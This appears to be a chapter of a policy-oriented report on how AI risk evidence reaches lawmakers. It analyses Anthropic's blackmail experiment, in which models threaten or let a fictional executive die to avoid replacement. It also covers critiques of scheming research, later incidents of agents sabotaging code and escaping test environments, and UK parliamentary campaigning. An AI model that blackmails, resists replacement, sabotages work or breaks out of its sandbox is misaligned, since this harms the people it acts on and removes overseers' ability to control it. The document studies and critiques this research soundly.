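On 20 June 2025, while California's legislature was working on SB 53, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI models at a fictional company blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to replace them. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed had asked for examples from existing systems, and this looked like one. People disagreed about what it proved because Anthropic had designed the situation to bring the behaviour out.

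### Sixteen models and one affair

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a model plays "Alex", which handles a company's email and can send messages without approval. The emails reveal that Kyle Johnson, a new executive, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and install a successor, and that he is having an affair. In the main version, the model has instructions to serve American interests, a goal the company is abandoning.

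Anthropic closed off most of the alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that anyone who took over from Johnson would agree with him. Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, and it could still accept being replaced or object politely.

Anthropic ran this version 100 times with each of 16 models. It then ran a second version in which the model had no assigned goal and its successor had the same priorities.

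| Model | Blackmail with goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail with replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
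| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

In a control version with neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed Johnson, so the affair alone was not enough to trigger the behaviour. Removing the goal conflict cut the average rate from 62% to 33%, but the effect varied widely by model. GPT-4.1 stopped completely, so its blackmail depended on the goal the researchers had assigned. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed him at a rate of 86%, which is harder to explain as obedience.

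Small changes in the prompt's wording also affected the blackmail rate. A short addition raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 0% to 12%. Explicit instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, reduced Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%.

Anthropic also tried a version it called "extremely contrived", in which Johnson is trapped in a server room and the model can cancel the emergency alert. Nine of the ten models in that test cancelled the alert at least some of the time.

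### What Anthropic concluded and what the headlines said

Anthropic wanted readers to conclude that models can behave this way without anyone programming or asking them to, and that current safety training doesn't reliably prevent it. A contrived scenario can support the claim that such behaviour is possible. Anthropic did not claim that it is common, knew of no case in real use, and expected real agents to have more options. It also admitted that placing all the clues side by side may have made the models more likely to use them.

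Someone who read only the headlines could easily have concluded that chatbots were already blackmailing people. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), which covered the first version of the result in May, included the important qualification "in simulations" in its title. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie* presented the June result as a general rule about chatbots, though the article itself described fictional emails. Fox 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* also omitted the fictional setup from its headline and explained it later in the article. After a video of an Anthropic official describing the tests resurfaced, NDTV reported that Claude "went rogue" under simulated pressure and planned an engineer's murder.

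Writers other than journalists also lost details. Salib (2025) wrote in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, first published in Lawfare, that AI systems had "blackmailed their human users" in simulations. He called blackmail "nearly ubiquitous" because the best-behaved of five models had chosen it 79% of the time. Seven of the 16 models tested had lower rates, including one that never chose blackmail. But Anthropic made this mistake easy, because the chart near the top of its own post shows only five models, all at 79% or above.

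Geoffrey Hinton made a stronger claim about a similar test by Apollo Research, in which a chatbot facing replacement copied itself to another server. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), he told a London audience that the chatbot really didn't want to be shut down and that "This has already happened". The transcripts show that a person had given the chatbot a goal and told it to care about that goal.

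### "Correct"

Five days after Anthropic published the study, its co-founder Jack Clark described it to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He called the test "an extreme experimental situation" and said such behaviour had not appeared in the real world (US Congress, 2025).

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about the server room version of the test. He wanted to know whether Alex, given the chance to let Kyle die, had chosen to save itself and "essentially, kill the human". Clark began to explain that Anthropic puts its models in extreme scenarios to study what they do. Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes", and Clark replied, "Correct."

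Krishnamoorthi introduced the story as an experiment, so he probably understood it. But his question left out how often the AI behaved this way and how unlikely the situation was. Anyone who saw only the end of the exchange would have heard an AI company's co-founder agree that an AI had killed someone.

Neal Dunn, a Republican, stressed that the blackmail was an experiment and then asked whether his own computer could turn on him and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it. He then moved on to Chinese models. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said a little later. His doubt was reasonable, since publishing a fault doesn't fix it. Clark could have told him that no model had blackmailed anyone in the control version, and that the danger depends partly on how much access people give an AI agent.

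Clark used the experiment to ask for more federal testing of AI models. He also argued that America could manage such risks at home but not in China, and recommended stronger controls on chip exports. Those controls would also hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors. No bill appears to cite the blackmail study, although the California committee's analysis of SB 53 had used other staged tests as evidence.

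### Chimpanzees and chatbots

Some of the most detailed criticism came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that takes catastrophic risk seriously. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of unintended goals, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which researchers took for language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

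Summerfield and colleagues said the scheming research had similar weaknesses, in that it relied on anecdotes, lacked controls and clear theories, and exaggerated its findings. One of their examples is the well-known story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. In a chess experiment, researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, though a model may have just played badly.

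The blackmail study avoids some of these criticisms because it had a control version and reported rates for 16 models. Summerfield and colleagues made a stronger objection, that its scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under heavy pressure. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The House members who wrote to NIST would have called this a construct validity problem.

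Summerfield and colleagues also suspected that many such tests only show models wavering between conflicting instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver too, without posing a threat to humanity. This may explain GPT-4.1, which stopped blackmailing when its assigned goal was removed. It explains Claude Opus 4 much less well, since nobody had told that model to keep itself running.

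Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In 500 further runs, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider this before acting. The model blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real (21% of the total), but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test (65% of the total). Anthropic took this as a hint that artificial tests may understate the problem. But these groups were based on the model's own answers, so whatever led it to write "real" may also have made blackmail more likely, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. A separate experiment, *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, found that telling models they might be in an evaluation improved their behaviour only slightly.

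Anthropic's language was the easiest problem to fix. Its post described models that "intentionally choose harmful actions", while Summerfield and colleagues compared a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. The comparison is less reassuring when the model has access to a company's email, because Johnson would receive the same threat whether or not the model was playing a role. Still, an overseer can learn what happened from the sentence "the model sent a threat in 96 of 100 runs", which leaves open whether the model wanted anything.

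Summerfield and colleagues acknowledged that their analogy fails in one respect, because AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve quickly. They agreed that researchers may sometimes need to publish early, but denied that the size of the possible harm justifies accepting weaker evidence.

### A crash test is also staged

Defenders of the experiment can reply that engineers crash cars into walls on purpose, and nobody dismisses the results because the crash was staged. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* similarly argues that researchers need to learn which conditions, even unusual ones, produce dangerous behaviour, and that they should also measure how hard that behaviour is to bring out.

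The reply works as a defence of testing but is a weaker reason to expect blackmail in ordinary use. Safety engineers know from accident records how often cars crash and at what speeds, but nobody has similar records of how often AI agents discover an affair minutes before they are due to be deleted.

Suppose companies give AI agents ten million tasks a day, one task in a million puts the agent in a situation like the one in the experiment, and the agent makes a threat in half of those cases. That would mean five threats a day. If the situation arose in only one task in a billion, there would be one threat every 200 days. A staged test can estimate how often an agent makes a threat in that situation, but the number of threats depends just as much on how often the situation arises.

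Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. AI models might also recognise tests and behave differently during them, without anyone programming them to.

A live demonstration is even less useful for estimating risk. CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure* lets visitors watch an AI agent go through the blackmail scenario. This is a good way to show that no person wrote the blackmail threat, a point that also surprised some British parliamentarians. But visitors can't tell from one run how often the agent resorts to blackmail, or what it does when nobody threatens it.

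### A White House adviser's dismissal

By April 2026 David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, had dismissed the study on television, in Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result", that the model was following a form of instruction, and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour in real-world use.

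Sacks was right that Anthropic had tuned the scenario. Anthropic itself had said that it kept changing the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. But most of the other models also blackmailed Johnson, although Anthropic had not tuned the prompts to them. Sacks also called blackmail "the only logical result" of the set-up, but a model could instead accept being replaced. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed Johnson in the main version, and Claude Haiku 3.5 did so one time in ten.

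Sacks was responding to a claim that had become exaggerated as people repeated it. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, had said that every model "burrowed into systems" it had no authority to enter, but in the blackmail test the researchers had given the models access to the email. Sacks evidently understood how the experiment worked, so explaining it to him again would probably not have helped, though a real case might have.

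### What 2026 added

Anthropic later offered an explanation for the blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with almost no practice in using tools such as email. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs tend to do in such stories. This explanation supports the critics who called the blackmail role-play, but it also means the blackmail exposed a real gap in safety training.

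The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on the blackmail test. A zero is less reassuring if the model was trained on similar questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got close to zero after such training, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. Training on advice to people with ethical dilemmas carried over better to those situations.

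In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in simulations, and some of the models secretly changed code or helped conceal fraud. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a project in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did. With only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. Lynch and colleagues published their transcripts and warned against ranking models by these rates, because they had searched for scenarios that made particular models fail. One of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues had written their critique.

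They also described a real incident that came close to the blackmail scenario. After a volunteer maintainer of a widely used piece of free software rejected a change offered by an AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Nobody had staged the dispute, but it is a single case and involved no threat to shut the agent down.

More serious incidents followed in July. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. House Democrats questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and in September International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reported that the Senate was investigating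 OpenAI.

Compared with the blackmail test, these incidents are much better evidence that AI agents can escape their limits and harm outsiders. They are weaker evidence about self-preservation, because the agents were already taking part in hacking exercises and may simply have pursued the task too far.

Congress responded more strongly to the break-ins than to the blackmail study, which suggests that legislators give more weight to real victims than to fictional ones. But staged tests can also prompt legislators to act. Late in 2026, government investigators asked the four most-used AI platforms to plan a terrorist attack in the United States, and all four did. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reported that a senator was preparing hearings. Legislators had less reason to doubt this result because terrorism was already a familiar danger and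 the testers worked for the government.

### Four questions to ask about a staged test

A legislator doesn't need to read the code to judge a result like the blackmail study, but does need answers to a few questions.

| Question | Answer for the blackmail study |
|---|---|
| How often did it happen? | In 0% to 96% of runs with a goal conflict and a threat of replacement, depending on the model |
| In how many versions of the scenario? | Two main versions with a replacement threat, plus variations, after repeated changes to raise the rate |
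| Compared with what? | No blackmail by any model without a threat or a goal conflict |
| How close was it to real use? | Fictional company, few alternatives, and no known real cases when Anthropic published |

The second question matters because a researcher who tries 200 versions and reports the most dramatic one has shown that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is easy to produce. The answer to the third can sound more reassuring than it is. A model that never blackmails anyone in 100 runs could still do so in up to about 3% of runs, which would be alarming in an agent that handles thousands of mailboxes.

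Clark could have told Krishnamoorthi most of this in three sentences: "In a made-up emergency, with few other ways to avoid replacement, most of the models we tested sometimes let a fictional man die. We excluded models that often cancelled the alarm even when they had nothing to gain from his death. We know of no real case, and we don't know how often a real system would face such a choice."

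## The UK Parliament: briefings that used the word extinction

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, put the extinction argument to British politicians more bluntly than Sam Altman had put it to the US Senate. From September 2024 its staff met lawmakers individually, told them that AI might wipe out humanity, and asked them to sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Parliamentary staff and MPs warned that nobody would sign it, but 125 lawmakers had signed by May 2026.

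### The statement

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser, gave the briefings, usually with a colleague, and has written two accounts of them. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) covers the period up to mid-May 2025, and *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* extends the account to February 2026. By then she had given 140 first briefings, 42% of them to MPs, 35% to members of the House of Lords (peers) and 22% to members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Fourteen of the 140 were to staff only.

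The statement begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction from AI, a reference to the one-sentence statement of 2023. It then contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

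ControlAI showed the statement to several MPs and staffers before the campaign had any momentum, and they all told García Martínez the same thing: "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." She kept the word because leading experts had used it and because she thought a few early reactions were too small a sample to justify changing a message she cared about. About a third of the parliamentarians she had briefed by May 2025 signed. In December, TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) put the total at more than 100.

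The MPs and staffers were wrong about the word, but the statement is also more cautious than it first appears. A signatory can accept that famous scientists are worried about extinction without sharing their worry. Labour members could easily support the call for regulation because their party's manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Members of other parties could sign and remind the government that it had not kept the promise.

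### What happened in the meetings

Between 80% and 85% of the first group of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in the office has time to read about AI. The deficit model, in which disagreement comes from missing knowledge, fits this audience better than it fits machine learning researchers.

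García Martínez found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive their users or resist shutdown. Senator Blumenthal had made the same assumption in 2023, when he spoke of a system "programmed to resist any turning off". Some parliamentarians also assumed that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. She answered that the system only has to work out that its developer's preferred strategy is not the best one for the system's own long-term goals.

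Her most memorable explanation was that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network learns from large amounts of data, and its makers cannot easily tell how it works by looking inside. The phrase corrects the misunderstanding about programming, and a politician can repeat it to a constituent. It does not show that AI is dangerous, since farmers safely grow wheat without understanding every gene in it.

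If she began with "AI poses an extinction risk", the listener would ask how, and she felt that she lacked the authority to answer convincingly on her own. She learned to first show parliamentarians the 2023 statement and its list of signatories ("Oh, there's even Bill Gates," some said), and then explain why those people were worried. This order probably made parliamentarians listen more patiently, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the names or the explanation persuaded them.

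She also compared AI with other dangerous technologies, arguing that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety just as engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its maximum load and drug companies must test a medicine before they sell it. Parliamentarians usually understood this. The comparison supports having a standard but doesn't specify what it should be, because nobody knows the equivalent of a maximum load for a frontier model. California's legislators had the same problem with SB 1047.

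Some parliamentarians suspected that company heads were exaggerating AI's power to attract investment. García Martínez called this a fair concern and pointed to people with less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. Another parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop a dangerous project. García Martínez suggested asking whether boards always prevent harm. This is a weak reply to someone who thinks boards are usually good enough, because it only challenges the belief that they are infallible.

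Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask what she could do, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." In later briefings, the briefer raised practical steps sooner. Lawmakers could sign, ask a question in Parliament, write an article or introduce the briefer to a colleague. Any backbencher could take these steps, though none of them would stop superintelligence.

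### What 125 signatures are worth

García Martínez knew that politicians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that a meeting has wasted their time, so she sensibly judged her success by what they did afterwards. A signature is better evidence of success than a compliment, though signing takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to vote a particular way.

The numbers come from the campaign itself. ControlAI's summary, by Andrea (2026), reported that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefed then supported the campaign, up from the third García Martínez reported in May 2025. She attributed the campaign's growing momentum partly to colleagues and constituents. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, and after 40 or 50 had signed, members began introducing her to colleagues. Outside events unrelated to extinction also helped, especially the spread of sexualised deepfakes.

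Many signatories may not have had a briefing first. On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-writer put the briefings' success rate at 48.5%, excluding people who signed without a meeting or before it started. They report about 160 meetings, so that rate gives about 78 signatures and would leave nearly 50 of the 125 unexplained by the briefings. They credit constituents' emails with five to ten signatures. The rest of the signatories may have heard the argument from a colleague, or may have signed because they trusted the colleague.

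ControlAI asked everybody to sign the same text, so nobody knows how many would have signed one that mentioned only national security. Researchers have tested such wording differences on the public, but the experiment would be hard to run in a parliament. If ControlAI had divided 140 parliamentarians equally between two versions, it could have reliably detected only a large difference, such as 50% signing one and 73% signing the other. The people who agreed to a 45-minute meeting about AI risk were also probably more receptive than those who ignored the invitation.

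The Forum evaluation compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. The evaluation was not independent, because both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI. ControlAI could also comment on the draft. The writers disclosed all this and published their figures, so readers can check the ranking in another way.

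The total given for ControlAI includes 32 members of devolved legislatures and about as many peers as MPs. Counting only MPs gives a less favourable result.

| Campaign | Goal | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
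| Big Ask | Binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

The evaluation dates ControlAI's start to December 2024, but García Martínez says the briefings began in September. Counting from September would lower the rate to about 28 MPs a year.

ControlAI still does respectably in the comparison, given that it had about three people working on the UK Parliament and no contacts there when it started. Most British voters had heard of the European Union before anyone asked for a referendum on it. Some 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign, and MPs who supported it only had to sign a parliamentary motion. But the Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, while the signatures ControlAI collected had not led to a law.

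ControlAI had also spent its time mostly with backbenchers, who do not decide what the government introduces. The evaluation counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet large employers, so this isn't proof of undue influence, but they heard the industry's case more often.

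### Two debates in the House of Lords

Several peers thanked ControlAI for its help during two House of Lords debates in January 2026. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January, after the head of MI5 had warned of AI systems that might evade human control. According to the official record on Parallel Parliament (2026), he asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity", to prevent its development in Britain and to seek an international ban.

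Peers had evidently remembered ControlAI's explanations. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, told the committee that AI systems are "grown" and not built piece by piece. Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, quoted Dario Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. García Martínez used the same remark in her briefings. Three peers cited the 2023 statement on extinction.

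In the second debate, on 29 January, speakers varied in how well they understood the argument behind the phrases they repeated. The Bishop of Hereford described "early experimental examples of super AI" that had threatened blackmail. The models in Anthropic's experiment were ordinary commercial ones, and the person they threatened was fictional. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, came much closer to the argument when he explained that a system might learn that resources, influence and protection from shutdown help it achieve its long-term goals. This is called instrumental convergence, and no senator had explained it as clearly in 2023. However, he defined a misaligned system as one whose goals "have been changed", whereas the usual worry is that training never gives the system the intended goals.

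Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, had called the second debate to ask for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister replied, Parallel Parliament's record shows five in favour of a moratorium or a ban. The other five opposed one or thought it would not work, although most of them took the danger seriously:

- Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, agreed that the world might face a catastrophe and called a moratorium "highly desirable", but thought it impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president.
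- Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, had consulted colleagues at the AI Security Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce it. He asked the government to consult on regulation instead, and to consider the pros and cons of legally compelling companies to open their models for safety testing.
- Lord Patel, another crossbencher, shared the fear of weapons beyond human control but preferred regulation, partly because AI might help to cure diseases.
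- Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first.
- Lord Stevenson, from Labour, hoped the government had no plan to suppress the technology and asked who would regulate it.

Most of these peers had already accepted that superintelligence was dangerous and were disputing the remedy, so telling them again that it might kill everyone would have been pointless. Markham objected partly to a "one-sided" moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed, but he also argued that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. Goldsmith had given grounds for doubting this three weeks earlier. The most advanced AI depends on huge data centres and on chips that only a few machines can make, so governments might be able to monitor both. An engineer's explanation of how inspectors would detect a secret project might have changed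 more votes than a warning from another Nobel laureate.

According to Andrea, ControlAI's theory is that governments will accept the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence only if they are deeply aware of the risk. The January debates partly support this. Briefings had made some peers more aware of the risk, but this did not settle whether a ban was possible.

### From "safety" to "security"

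Neither minister who replied for the government used the word "extinction". On 8 January, Lord Leong said the MI5 warning "was not regarding panic or science fiction scenarios". Three weeks later, Foster asked the government to formally acknowledge the risk of extinction. In reply, Baroness Lloyd promised to keep AI "secure and controllable", listed the government's investments in it, and called AI "a driver of national renewal".

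The government adopted the word "safety" for the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, quotes the government's definition of the term as the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. The definition covers both a biased hiring program and a machine that nobody could switch off. Representatives of 28 countries backed a joint declaration at the summit, and Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute to test new models.

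In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, complained in the Lords that this had muddled "two distinct concepts". He wanted a wider idea of safety that included damage to people's finances and mental health. In a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, the former defence secretary Des Browne pointed out that under either name the institute could examine models only if companies agreed.

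The government was still worried about loss of control despite the institute's new name. In a speech at the 2025 Munich Security Conference, which García Martínez quotes to parliamentarians, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". In December the institute warned that loss of control could, in the worst case, be irreversible. It also ran a £15 million alignment research programme. By contrast, when the American institute dropped "safety" from its name, Howard Lutnick's list of its tasks left out loss of control.

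The word "security" tends to direct attention to deliberate harm to the state, such as cyberattacks. In February 2026 Leong told the Lords that AI more capable than people could significantly affect "the UK's economy and national security", according to Parallel Parliament. That statement is true whether superintelligence brings unemployment, a stronger China or human extinction, so a minister can make it without having to decide between them.

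ControlAI also came to put more emphasis on security. The statement had always mentioned both extinction risk and national security, so a signature doesn't show which concern moved the person who signed. The Forum evaluation described the signatures as recognising extinction risk, while Andrea described them as recognising a national security threat. By July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) also presented the campaign in terms of security. Baroness Berger, the Labour peer leading the campaign, told Ahmed that the threat was existential, but she also wanted serious investment in British AI.

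### Alex Sobel's bill

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, used the campaign's language in a proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored the amendment with him.

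On 8 September, Sobel went further and introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in the UK. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, reports that the bill would create criminal offences with large fines or prison sentences, restrict work that might lead to superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told MPs that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". One difficulty in calling loss of control a security threat is that there is no enemy, and Sobel's image helps by presenting the AI itself as one.

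The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously harm the UK's security because it is able to displace, subvert or get round the human authorities responsible. Few MPs would want to legalise such a system. But a company cannot measure a model's capacity for this harm before training it, whereas it could have measured the computing operations that SB 1047 counted. Two experts might also disagree about whether a finished model qualifies. The main dispute is whether anyone is about to build such a system, and a sceptic could accept the definition and still think that nobody is.

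Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A ban goes much further than the regulation Labour had already promised, so the letter is better evidence of serious alarm among some lawmakers than the original statement was. It doesn't show how many of them would vote against their own party leaders.

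The bill had little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under a rule that gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for new legislation, and bills introduced this way rarely get enough parliamentary time without the government's support. Members often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Parliament scheduled the next stage, a second reading, for 13 November.

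The government had already refused to support the bill. On the day Sobel introduced it, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers did not consider it the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

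## Controlled tests of how AI risk is worded

ControlAI's signatures don't show whether the word "extinction" helped or hurt. Finding out requires giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a message and comparing their responses. Several teams have tested messages about AI this way, mostly on paid online survey respondents. The one large experiment on legislators used messages about competition and ethics, not extinction.

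### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

In an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office got one of six emails at random. The email told a story, offered expert information, or (as the control) only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. As examples of the stories, Schiff and Schiff later cited one about the growing rivalry between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

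Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked through to the material, or signed up for or attended a webinar on AI. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 5% of the control offices had engaged, the figures would be 6.4% for expert information and 6.7% for stories, a difference of about seven offices in a group of 2,400. Stories therefore did as well as expert information, but the experiment doesn't show that they did better. The competition and ethics versions also did equally well with offices of both parties.

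A click is weak evidence of persuasion, because an aide may click out of curiosity or to find something to argue with. Nobody tested whether the legislators understood the material or voted differently afterwards. The experiment is more useful for deciding whom to write to, since offices in well-staffed legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that stories can backfire. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* reports on five randomised trials of emails to legislators about drug and alcohol problems. In the first two, stories about the sender's own experience or reasons for studying the subject increased clicks on a fact sheet. In later trials, stories about somebody else reduced clicks. This may not hold for AI, since the story about Robert Williams was also about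 somebody else. AI safety researchers have no personal experience of an AI catastrophe to describe, but they can explain why they took up the work.

A story may get attention and still fail to persuade. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. In another set of trials, described in Penn State's *Advancing relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis*, the most dependable improvements came from putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and writing to members of the relevant committee, which had little to do with the message itself.

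### How AI became a party issue

Some ways of describing a problem divide legislators by party. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied the passage of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. The study was not an experiment, and only about 2% of the legislators they emailed took part in the survey.

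Democrats and Republicans agreed more about whether AI's risks were a major concern than about how to address them. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans picked the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

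Idaho's 2019 law covers software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that the bias was theoretical or did not exist. The bill's Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, saying that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". Legislators dropped the requirement to show that the software was free from bias, kept public access to its workings, and passed the bill with support from both parties. Two years later, a Colorado bill about discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

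However, wording was not the only difference. The Idaho bill had lost its hardest requirement, and the bail industry, whose business the software threatened, had helped write it. Jacobson and colleagues also found that academics testified for a Colorado facial recognition bill, which won some Republican votes, but did not testify for the insurance bill.

The cases studied by Jacobson and colleagues suggest that keeping the problem vague may help to get regulation started. This advice is awkward for AI safety researchers, whose critics already complain of vague claims. The parties may also stop agreeing once somebody writes down what companies must do, and Jacobson and colleagues warn of such "pseudo-consensus". None of the cases concerned catastrophic risk, so they can't show whether the extinction argument would divide the parties.

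### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many critics share this worry. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into steps:

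1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI.
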